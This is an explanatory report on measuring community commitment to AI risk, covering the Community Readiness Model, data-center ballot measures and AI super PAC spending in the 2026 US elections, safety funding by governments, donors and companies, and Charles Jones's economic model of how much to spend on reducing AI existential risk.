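Two people score each interview separately. They start at level 1 and move up only if the whole description of the next level is true, though they can give a score between two levels. After agreeing on a score for each dimension, they average the scores across interviews, and then average the five dimensions. They round the result down to avoid planning a program too ambitious for the town. A January 2026 guide from Colorado State University still uses nine levels and five dimensions.

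The climate scale separates concern from commitment. Informants may rate residents' concern at ten out of ten, but scorers ignore that number and use the explanation behind it. However worried residents are, the town cannot score above level 4 if only a few of them take part. One interview question asks how many residents would pay more, for example in taxes.

### A worried town without money

Suppose Ruth's town wants to prevent phone scams in which criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice. Organizers interview a council member, a police officer, a bank manager, a nurse, a pastor and a retired teacher. All six say that residents are extremely worried. Their interviews get invented scores of 2, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2 and 2 for resources, which average 2.0. Scores for the other dimensions are averaged the same way.

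| Dimension | Average | What the informants describe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of efforts | 3.0 | Some residents have heard of the bank's leaflets, but know little else |
| Leadership | 3.5 | Council members think scams may be a concern, and one or two want to act |
| Community climate | 5.5 | Residents attend monthly meetings, and a few have begun to speak out |
| Knowledge of the issue | 4.0 | Some know a little about how the scams work and that neighbors have lost money |
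| Resources | 2.0 | The library offers a room, and the leaflet money runs out in June |

The overall score is (3.0 + 3.5 + 5.5 + 4.0 + 2.0) ÷ 5 = 3.6, which rounds down to 3, or vague awareness. This poorly describes a town where people attend a monthly meeting about scams. Organizers who relied on it might put up posters and hold potlucks, two of the handbook's suggestions for that stage that residents no longer need.

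The five separate scores are more useful. The Tri-Ethnic Center recommends raising the lowest first, which here means resources. The organizers would next find volunteers, a local expert or a possible grant, and then get someone to work out how to use them. After that they could start applying for money.

They would also need the council's support. The council's readiness score is low enough that the handbook favors personal meetings over presentations to a large group. Someone the members trust should visit them one at a time, ideally with a resident who has lost money to a scam, because the handbook expects people at low levels of readiness to respond more to stories than to statistics. Residents are already at the stage where the handbook suggests public forums to plan what to do, but a permanent hotline with paid staff would have to wait.

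The town scores low for resources because it has no money. That score falls in the stage called denial or resistance, although nobody in the example is denying anything. The town's overall score would not be unusual. *Using the Community Readiness Model to Select Communities* reports interviews about childhood obesity in ten American communities, where the informants included the mayor or city manager. The communities' overall scores ranged from 2.97 to 5.36, with an average of 4.28.

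### How far to trust the scores

People who score the same interview tend to agree. *SaludABLEOmaha*, a study of a Latino community in Nebraska, cites agreement 92% of the time. In Germany, *Community Readiness for the Promotion of Physical Activity in Older Adults* found correlations of 0.67 to 0.81 between two scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement. But agreement only shows that the scorers interpreted the interviews similarly. If an informant is wrong about the town, both scorers will record the same mistake.

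Informants may well be wrong about their community's views, since several are usually officials or other leaders, and politicians often misjudge public opinion. Muellmann, Brand and colleagues conducted 55 interviews about exercise for older people in four German communities and noticed that some informants gave their own views instead of the community's (*How many key informants are enough?*, 2021). A short poll of randomly chosen residents would be a sensible check on the climate score.

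The German study also tested whether a few interviews are enough. It compared the first five informants in each community with seven to ten new ones. Their average scores differed by up to 0.67 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the confidence interval for the largest difference ran from −0.27 to 1.61, so the two groups could have differed by about a stage and a half. Scores changed little after about ten interviews, which makes ten a better target than six. Even then, new informants sometimes described local programs that nobody had mentioned before.

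In a newer critique, *The Community Readiness Instrument*, Ricciutti, Cureton and Zhang (2026) argue that the original method has no statistically tested questionnaire and that six to eight people can't represent most communities. They propose a survey that many residents can fill in. They tested it on 496 students and staff at one university, asking about student substance use, so it hasn't yet been shown to work in a town. A questionnaire also makes it easier for people to express support without giving up time or money, whereas an interviewer can ask who came to the meetings.

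A more basic objection is that real communities may not follow the model's fixed order of stages. *Community Readiness for Adopting a Physical Activity Program for People With Arthritis* lists among the model's premises that communities move through stages and need different help at each one. The handbook allows scores to fall as well as rise, and says an incident can change how quickly a community advances. A town can also be ahead on one dimension and behind on another, since each is scored separately, but the order of stages within each dimension is fixed.

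Nearly everyone in a town might be willing to vote for a tax to fund AI inspectors, even if nobody attends meetings about it. A strict scorer would stop at level 4 on community climate, because level 5 requires participation, and so wouldn't consider the tax increase mentioned at level 7. Yet this town may be more committed than one where 30 people meet every month and the rest would vote no. Olson's reasoning suggests that such towns could be common, since a vote on a shared tax avoids the free-rider problem that keeps people from volunteering. The advice to begin with awareness and small meetings could delay a vote the town was ready to hold.

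The lowest score is also ambiguous. *A rural community moves closer to sustainable obesity prevention* describes the first stage as one in which people don't generally recognize an issue as a problem, "or it may truly not be an issue". A town that scores 1 on AI risk may be ignoring a danger or correctly judging that it has none, and the method provides no way to distinguish the two.

Searches found no one who had applied the Community Readiness Model to AI risk. The Tri-Ethnic Center's *Community Readiness Model* lists uses on issues from suicide and domestic violence to animal control. The closest use on a technology was in Brazil, where *Community Readiness Model Applied in Older Adults* assessed older people's readiness for digital brain training.

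The model could probably be useful for fraud, chatbots in schools or data centers, which residents can observe and a council can act on. The handbook allows an organization to count as a community, so a user could even apply the model to a legislature or a city department. The model fits catastrophic risk badly because, from level 4 upward, its scale for knowledge of the issue requires residents to know that the problem occurs locally. No town can meet that condition for an event that has never happened anywhere, so researchers would have to rewrite the scale before using it to compare communities on catastrophic risk.

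## How voters acted in the 2026 elections and local ballots

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, and voters in 38 local jurisdictions also decided 41 measures on data centers. In the exit poll that CNN reported, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI drove the vote of only 1%. Yet the side that favored limits on data centers won 40 of the 41 local measures.

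### Why the three figures differ

SSRS, a research company, conducted the exit poll. It combines thousands of interviews from before an election with others at polling places, then adjusts the figures to match the results (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*). SSRS conducted the 2025 poll for six news organizations (CBS News, 2025). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) reported the same 23% and 33% from NBC. The matching figures almost certainly come from one poll, so they don't confirm each other.

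SSRS let voters call as many issues important as they liked. AI and data centers were crucial or major issues for 56%, while about 90% said the same of corruption or the cost of living. The 56% say they took AI into account, but many of them would presumably have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned it.

Cygnal's question was a much stricter test of how much AI mattered to voters. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". His wording suggests that people chose from a list, so AI counted only if they put it above every other option. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

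The ballot measures covered only data centers, so the same voter could call AI a major factor in the exit poll, tell Cygnal that prices drove her vote, and still vote for a ban.

### What the 41 measures did

Before the election, Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) listed 28 measures that would restrict data centers and 13 that would make them easier to build, using a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 of the other measures.

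The count of 40 wins overstates how many separate decisions voters made and how similar those decisions were. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and four of those reversed rezoning decisions in a single city, Wilmington. WVXU's list of the Ohio results includes 11 measures that banned data centers altogether or above a certain size. Another measure on the list, in the village of Perry, requires developers who want tax incentives to post a bond guaranteeing the jobs and revenue they promise. It passed with 87% of the vote, more than any of the bans. Perry's voters seem to have wanted the jobs and revenue but doubted that developers would deliver them without a guarantee.

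Elsewhere, towns in Maine considered temporary moratoriums, and the seven Illinois measures were only advisory. A far stricter measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes the Kansas ban, but its headline is misleading because none of the votes were statewide.

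Many of the bans also allow ordinary data centers. The usual limit is 25 megawatts of electricity demand, which National Law Review says generally excludes the giant campuses that train and run AI systems but allows smaller facilities. Critics have questioned whether that number has a clear technical basis.

The places that voted were also not typical. Most states require a petition or some other sign of public support before a measure can reach the ballot, according to The Standard's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). A town where nobody objected to data centers would probably have had no vote. In Trenton, Ohio, though, residents needed only 128 signatures and collected 336 valid ones. The city council argued that they needed 820, but the state's supreme court unanimously disagreed, as WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026)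 reports.

This selection probably doesn't explain most of the result. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters nationwide said they would oppose a new data center in their community, so limits would likely have passed in many towns that didn't vote on them.

### What three Ohio cities stood to lose

In Piqua, 67% voted to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, and more than 70% voted to remove three of the five city commissioners, including the mayor, for supporting a data center, according to WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). The commission had approved a data center for Meta. In a statement carried by WHIO-TV's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua*, the city said Meta would invest about $1 billion. The city expected more than 1,000 construction jobs for three to five years, then 100 permanent jobs paying an average of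 $100,000, and significant new local tax revenue. Meta had also pledged $8 million for the police and fire departments.

Much of the anger in Piqua was about how officials had made the decision. A non-disclosure agreement kept Meta's name from the public for months, according to WHIO-TV's *Meta pledges $8 million for Piqua emergency equipment amid data center plan*. The commission then approved the project by an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings. Marty Pollock, a voter, told WVXU it felt "like it was done sneakily". Paul Simmons, a commissioner who had opposed the project, said people who spoke at meetings "had been ignored, made fun of, treated horribly", according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). After the recall, the new commission chose Simmons as mayor.

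Piqua may not have given up any of Meta's money, because the city said after the vote that it was unclear whether the ban affected a project already under way. If the data center opens as planned, residents will get the jobs and taxes and lose only what later projects would have brought. They will vote on another amendment to the same part of the city charter on February 2, 2027, according to WHIO-TV's *ELECTION 2026* (2026).

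That day, Miami County, which includes Piqua, also asked voters to approve an additional tax for parks, and 59% did. Cara Fry, a Piqua voter, said this and a tax for mental health services were her most important issues. Voting for either tax was a clearer financial commitment than voting for the ban, which didn't require anyone to pay.

The cost of Trenton's vote can be estimated. About 80% of voters supported a 25-megawatt limit while Prologis, a property developer, was preparing to build a data center ten times that size. WVXU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reports that the city had excused Prologis from 75% of the property tax on its buildings for 15 years. Even with that tax break, the city and its schools would collect about $1.3 million a year, and Prologis promised 120 jobs with a $9 million payroll.

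If the vote stopped the project, the lost revenue would be about $163 a year for each of Trenton's 8,197 registered voters, or nearly $14 a month. That is more than the $10 monthly fee for fighting climate change that 68% of Americans opposed in 2018. The comparison is rough because households would not be billed for the lost revenue, and the schools' share may also benefit families outside the city.

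Prologis says the vote doesn't affect its project. A lawyer for Conserve Ohio, which helped residents draft such measures, disagrees because builders had done only site work by election day. WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* explains that Ohio courts haven't settled when a project this large gains vested rights, which would let it continue under the old rules. Trenton's voters may therefore have given up $163 a year each, or nothing if the project can continue.

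Urbana took the largest visible risk. Its voters approved a limit of 7.5 megawatts with 77% in favor and removed their mayor. The developer Thor Equities was already suing the city over earlier restrictions and had offered it $50 million to settle and allow the data center. WYSO reports that the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps fighting the case. Some residents probably thought the city would win, and nobody yet knows how the limit affects the lawsuit. But voters who knew about the offer had to weigh a large sum against the limit, so Urbana's vote is better evidence of commitment than a vote in a town with no such offer.

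### Two towns that sided with developers

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, was the exception among the 41. Residents proposed an additional review for industrial projects after learning that Applied Digital would build a large data center there. About three-fourths of voters rejected the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026). One councilman had warned that the company might respond by having its site removed from the town limits, which could have left Harwood with the data center next door but without the tax revenue.

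Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer on December 1, approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm, a California company, had started building. About 65% of some 1,006 voters were in favor, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The company must repay the bonds, and the city excuses it from 65% of its property tax for 30 years. A local legislator promised more than 200 permanent jobs. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought the city was giving away too much. She believed Serverfarm's spending, including $150,000 for the schools, had helped win people over.

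In both towns the data center was already coming, and voters could easily see what they might lose. This may have mattered more than any difference in how they felt about AI. But it doesn't fully explain the results, because Piqua's project was under way too and its voters still passed a ban. Harwood's officials also had the advantage of writing the ballot question. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the review, said that with such wording "even I would've voted no".

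These results hardly change the overall count. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia tally from November 4 in which 46 of the 47 measures decided that year favored limits. Another vote, on prohibiting data centers, was due in North Dakota on December 15.

### What the votes accepted as a problem

The local campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water, noise, land and secrecy. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers gave their reasons in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is the closest any quoted answer comes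 to mentioning catastrophic risk.

Distrust of AI may contribute more to opposition to data centers than people's stated reasons suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that a majority of voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data center in their community. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

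This correlation has at least three possible explanations. People who dislike AI may oppose data centers because they want less of it. Residents who spend a year fighting a data center may come to dislike AI as a result. Or something else may cause both views. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connected voters' frustration with AI to their long-standing distrust of large technology companies, and that distrust could make someone dislike both chatbots and data centers. Voters answer an exit poll only once, so it can't show which view came first or whether either caused the other.

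The exit polls show that many people opposed data centers without thinking AI was harmful. In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, between 55% and 58% of voters said AI would hurt society, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation. If the national share was 58% and all of those voters opposed a local data center, they would account for 58 of the 76 percentage points of opposition. The other 18 points would have to come from the 42% who didn't think AI was harmful, so at least 43% of that group would have opposed one too.

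An experiment could separate the motives better. Researchers could describe a building to everyone with the same noise, water use and tax revenue, but tell a random half that it would train AI systems and the other half that it would store films and bank records. If opposition was equally strong in both groups, AI itself would have little to do with it. Buchanan noticed something similar in focus groups, where telling people that data centers support navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, who replied that those services already worked fine.

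People voted on where companies may build data centers, and no measure set rules for what AI systems may do. The votes show that many communities accept some present harms of AI as a problem, but they show very little about whether those communities accept catastrophic risk. The bans also may not reduce the amount of computing much. Baron Fung, an industry analyst, told Reuters that developers would probably move projects elsewhere rather than abandon them. Data center capacity under construction in the US grew by 48% in the six months to June 2026, despite the local opposition.

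### Money for and against regulation

The dispute over regulating AI systems themselves took place mainly in races for Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money but can't give it to candidates. The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

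The table combines Stan's figures with those of Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

| Candidate and race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary for a House seat in New York | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against him; Public First, about $15 million for him | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, Democratic House primary | Public First, over $1.6 million for her | Won |
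| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, House seat in Florida | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for him in the primary season | Won in November |
| Darline Graham, Republican, Senate seat in South Carolina | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for her | Lost |

Bores, who had helped write New York's RAISE Act, lost his June primary to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who cared about the subject could happily have chosen either candidate. The race was therefore a poor test of whether voters reward politicians for regulating AI, and Bores's defeat doesn't show that they rejected his law. Money evidently couldn't guarantee him a win, since Public First alone spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Miller and colleagues nonetheless describe him as buried by Big Tech's money.

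The networks' overall records are even less informative. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Among competitive races, its allies spent the most on Graham's. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

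As Olson's theory predicts, this money came largely from a few rich donors and companies with a lot at stake, so it is poor evidence of the public's commitment. Anthropic's support for Public First is harder to explain as simple self-interest, since stronger safeguards would also bind Anthropic. The company may think the rules are good, or expect them to burden its competitors more.

### Whether voters punished the industry

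Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their candidates had campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after attacking his opponent, Jon Husted, over tax breaks for developers. Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on construction, defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. Miller and colleagues saw the results as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. A Republican lobbyist told them that her party's talk of beating China in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

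Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo have some statistical evidence for this view. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The connection remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics, so party alone doesn't explain it.

A simpler explanation is that voters turned against the president's party for other reasons. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most voters disapproved of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. The survey researchers don't list opinions of the economy among their adjustments. Someone whose electricity bill has doubled might oppose a data center and vote against the party in power, even if no candidate had mentioned AI.

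Some results also fit a national swing better than a revolt against AI. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those whose backers wanted more regulation. Candidates who changed their position on data centers don't seem to have gained much. Abbott announced that Texas would stop issuing data center permits, and he lost. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also grew more skeptical of data centers, and he won. Texans may have doubted that Abbott meant it, especially since the state kept issuing some permits after his announcement. But the difference in party is enough to explain the two results.

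The swing probably explains most of the Democrats' gains. In close races, particularly in Ohio and Texas, opposition to data centers may have added a little, which can be enough to decide the result. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing Democrats' gains in districts where the candidates disagreed about data centers with their gains in otherwise similar districts where the candidates agreed. If the gains were equal, the issue did little for Democrats.

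A national swing is a much weaker explanation for what happened to local officials. In Piqua and Urbana, voters decided whether to remove specific officials, most of them for supporting a specific project, and at least 70% voted for removal in each case. Kimbe Lange, who helped organize the Piqua petition, said as many Republicans as Democrats had signed it, according to WHIO-TV's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026). Turnout was only about 36%, so the angriest residents may have had more influence than they would have in a higher-turnout election. Even so, council members elsewhere in Ohio who are considering a data center now have good reason to expect that they could lose their seats if they approve it.

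## Money committed, and how much the risk would justify

Spending is better evidence of commitment than a data center ban, which gives up revenue the town has never received. How much the spending shows about a community depends on whose money it is and what it buys.

### What governments spend

The figures below come from the European Commission, the American and Canadian budgets, and the British institute's own account of its funding. They all predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so current budgets may be higher.

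| Body | Funding | What the money pays for | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | Tests of advanced models; research on misuse and loss of control | 96 pence a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million (2024, when it was the AI Safety Institute) | Voluntary tests of models; measurement standards | 3 cents a year |
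| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to start (2024) | Enforcement of the EU's AI law; promotion of AI in Europe | 10 cents in all |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Research and testing | 24 cents a year |

None of these sums exactly measures spending on catastrophic risk. The EU AI Office encourages businesses to adopt AI as well as policing the companies that build it, and the British institute studies crime and hacking as well as loss of control. The sums also leave out some relevant spending, such as a £59 million program at Britain's research agency ARIA on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Even after generous adjustments, the American figure would still be only a few cents a person.

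Tax money is the most direct evidence that a whole community is paying, because nobody can opt out, but it is weaker evidence that the community wants to pay. Few voters have heard of these institutes, and a legislature can approve a sum this small without anyone having to defend it.

### What donors give

Stephen McAleese, who tracks funding for the field, estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, gave about $46 million for AI safety in 2023 and was probably the largest funder in the world. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The largest single gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. The work these funders count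 as safety includes technical research, advice to governments, training for students and public campaigns.

There is no good count of small donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute held a public fundraiser in December 2025, its first in six years, with a target of $6 million. A grant from Tallinn's fund matched the first $1.6 million, so one rich donor supplied part of the money even in a public campaign.

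A few people who made fortunes in technology take the danger very seriously, but their gifts are poor evidence that communities do. With no change in public opinion, the field would lose much of its charitable funding if Moskovitz and Tallinn both lost interest, and a new billionaire donor could double that funding.

### What companies disclose

Companies probably spend more on AI safety than governments and foundations combined, but they disclose little about it. In October 2023 four leading developers and several philanthropists announced a joint fund of just over $10 million for safety research. Two years later the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, without saying how much each would get.

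In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic began to report how it divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives 6% to 12% for safety monitoring, but the 12% is probably a different measurement, since EconoTimes reports it as the share for research and development led by AI systems.

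Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates from the company's stock market filing that at least 73% of its computing went to something other than paying customers. If all of that computing was for research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work used about $390 million of computing in six months, or 2.4% of the company's revenue. The true figure could be lower, because the 73% includes computing for free users, but it could not be much above $540 million, which is 6% of everything Anthropic spent on computing. These estimates exclude salaries.

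So one company may have spent more on computing for safety in half a year than the four government bodies spend in a full year. But Anthropic decides what counts as safety. Work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell, and Gan notes outsiders have trouble telling safety research from research that makes models more capable. Anthropic says outside evaluators will monitor these measurements.

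In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team never received computing power on that scale. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded because it excluded computing power acquired later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of what it has today is only 2.5% of what it will have in three years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but that figure is a share of computing power only, which is one part of a research budget.

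Safety budgets do not record the cost of delays. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 filing that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety there, presumably because it wants to look like a normal company to investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's legal form requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows its directors to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but does not set an amount.

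Some of the money addresses other dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment to study economic disruption.

### Against what the industry invests

The four government budgets, Open Philanthropy's grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, all from 2023 to 2025, add up to roughly $230 million, even counting all of the EU's initial funding as one year's. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, so the public and charitable money was less than 0.1% of that. Including other funders would raise the total, but it would have to be more than ten times as large to reach 1% of corporate investment.

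The gap is likely to grow. Goldman Sachs estimates that spending on computing, data centers and power for AI will total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, an average of nearly $1.3 trillion a year, according to R&D World.

Comparing safety spending with investment in AI shows what the industry cares about, but not how much safety spending would be enough. Airlines spend far more on fuel than on inspections, and that alone doesn't show that flying is dangerous. A benchmark for safety spending has to be based on how large the risk is and how much people would pay to avoid it.

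### Jones's benchmark

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, sets a benchmark for how much spending the risk would justify. Jones assumes that companies will keep developing AI, so the only choice is how much to spend on making it less dangerous.

He starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists infer this value largely from the extra pay people accept for taking small risks of death. Suppose roofers accept an extra $1,000 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed. Ten thousand roofers would together receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them would die. The figure describes how people trade money against small changes in risk, not the price at which anyone would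 sell their life.

The rest is arithmetic:

1. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person.
2. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year.
3. American income per head is about $86,000, according to an article for Stanford's business school by Gilson (2026), so $5,000 is 5.8% of it. Jones rounds this down to 5% of GDP.
4. If the spending can remove only half of the risk, the benefit halves, to $2,500 a year or 2.9% of income.

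At $5,000 a year for each of 340 million Americans, removing the whole risk would be worth at most $1.7 trillion a year, and a program that might fail would be worth less.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that people make sacrifices on this scale. By his figures, the disease killed about 0.3% of those it threatened, and the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity. He reasons that if many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

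He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which assumed a death rate of 0.44%, society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

The comparison has another weakness that matters more here: people who stayed home in April 2020 were mostly protecting themselves. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists whose study Jones cites, found that consumer visits to businesses fell by 60%, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. No household can protect itself from the risk of extinction from AI in this way. The pandemic shows that people will give up a lot to avoid death, but it is weak evidence that they will pay for protection they have to share.

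### The full model

The benchmark leaves out how well the money works. The paper's March 2025 version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adds this in a model of people who choose between consuming now and improving their chance of surviving a one-time danger. The risk that remains after spending can be written as:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can ever remove, and z is total spending in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets δ at 1%, φ and ξ at one half, the time until the danger arrives at ten years, and the weight on future generations at zero. The table shows the model's recommended yearly spending when one assumption changes.

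| Change from the baseline | Yearly spending (% of GDP) | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
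| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and optimal spending was still zero in 13% of the runs. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't the odds that spending is worthwhile in the real world.

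The model's results are also hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. In the baseline, each American would give up 15.8% of about $85,000 a year for ten years, or $134,000, to reduce the risk by 0.33 percentage points. That comes to about $40 million for each expected life saved, four times the assumed value. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, would work out to about $25 million per life. The model appears to compare a value of life measured in single years of income with spending that continues for ten years, and this mismatch of units is the likely cause. With consistent units, a purely self-interested American who accepted the baseline assumptions would pay nothing.

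That result depends heavily on the guesses, so it isn't fatal to Jones's argument. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, the first dollars spent would save lives at about $5 million each, which would be a good buy. Cheap remedies would strengthen the case further. A $10 billion program would be worth its price if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by about three in a million, which would prevent 1,000 expected American deaths. The case for spending more than governments do now is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

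Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar view with a different model. They find that even if the probability of catastrophe is around 1%, which they describe as the bottom end of expert opinion, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. They compare a risky future with one in which prosperity is certain, so the 10% is for complete safety, which is not an available option. They also assume that advanced AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, which gives people in the model far more to lose.

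### Does a value from small risks apply to catastrophe?

A roofer who wants $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk wouldn't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. The larger sum is more than most people earn in a year, and she could lose her house by paying it. Jones's model partly accounts for this by making each dollar matter more to people as they have less money. When they give up 15.8% of their income, the last dollar they give up matters about 41% more to them than the first. He also tried a value of $5 million per life, which roughly halves the recommended spending.

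There are also reasons to adjust upward. Unlike the roofer's death, extinction would leave no families behind. Most people would probably pay more to prevent extinction, even if their own chance of dying were the same. The selfish baseline leaves this out, and the last row of the table shows how much even modest concern for future people adds.

The value placed on a life also depends on income. Agencies in poorer countries use much lower figures because people there have less money to trade for safety. The same method would therefore justify far less spending per head in Nigeria than in the US, even if people in both countries faced the same risk of death. For communities outside the countries that build AI, the benchmark reflects ability to pay more than the size of the danger.

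### Who sets the probability?

In the simple benchmark, the justified budget depends almost entirely on the probability chosen. Removing the risk is worth $5,000 a person each year if the probability is 1%, and $500 if it is 0.1%. Jones reports that at 0.1%, the optimal spending in his model is zero. He chose 1% as a conservative figure, well below the researchers' median estimate. But those researchers have no record of successful forecasts about extinction, and their answers changed with the wording of the question.

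In Gilson's article, Jones replies that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want action, because 1% is enough. This addresses the view that the danger is real but unlikely, but not the objection that there is no evidence for 1%, or even for 0.1%. Jones concedes that he can't give an exact figure for spending, but says "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

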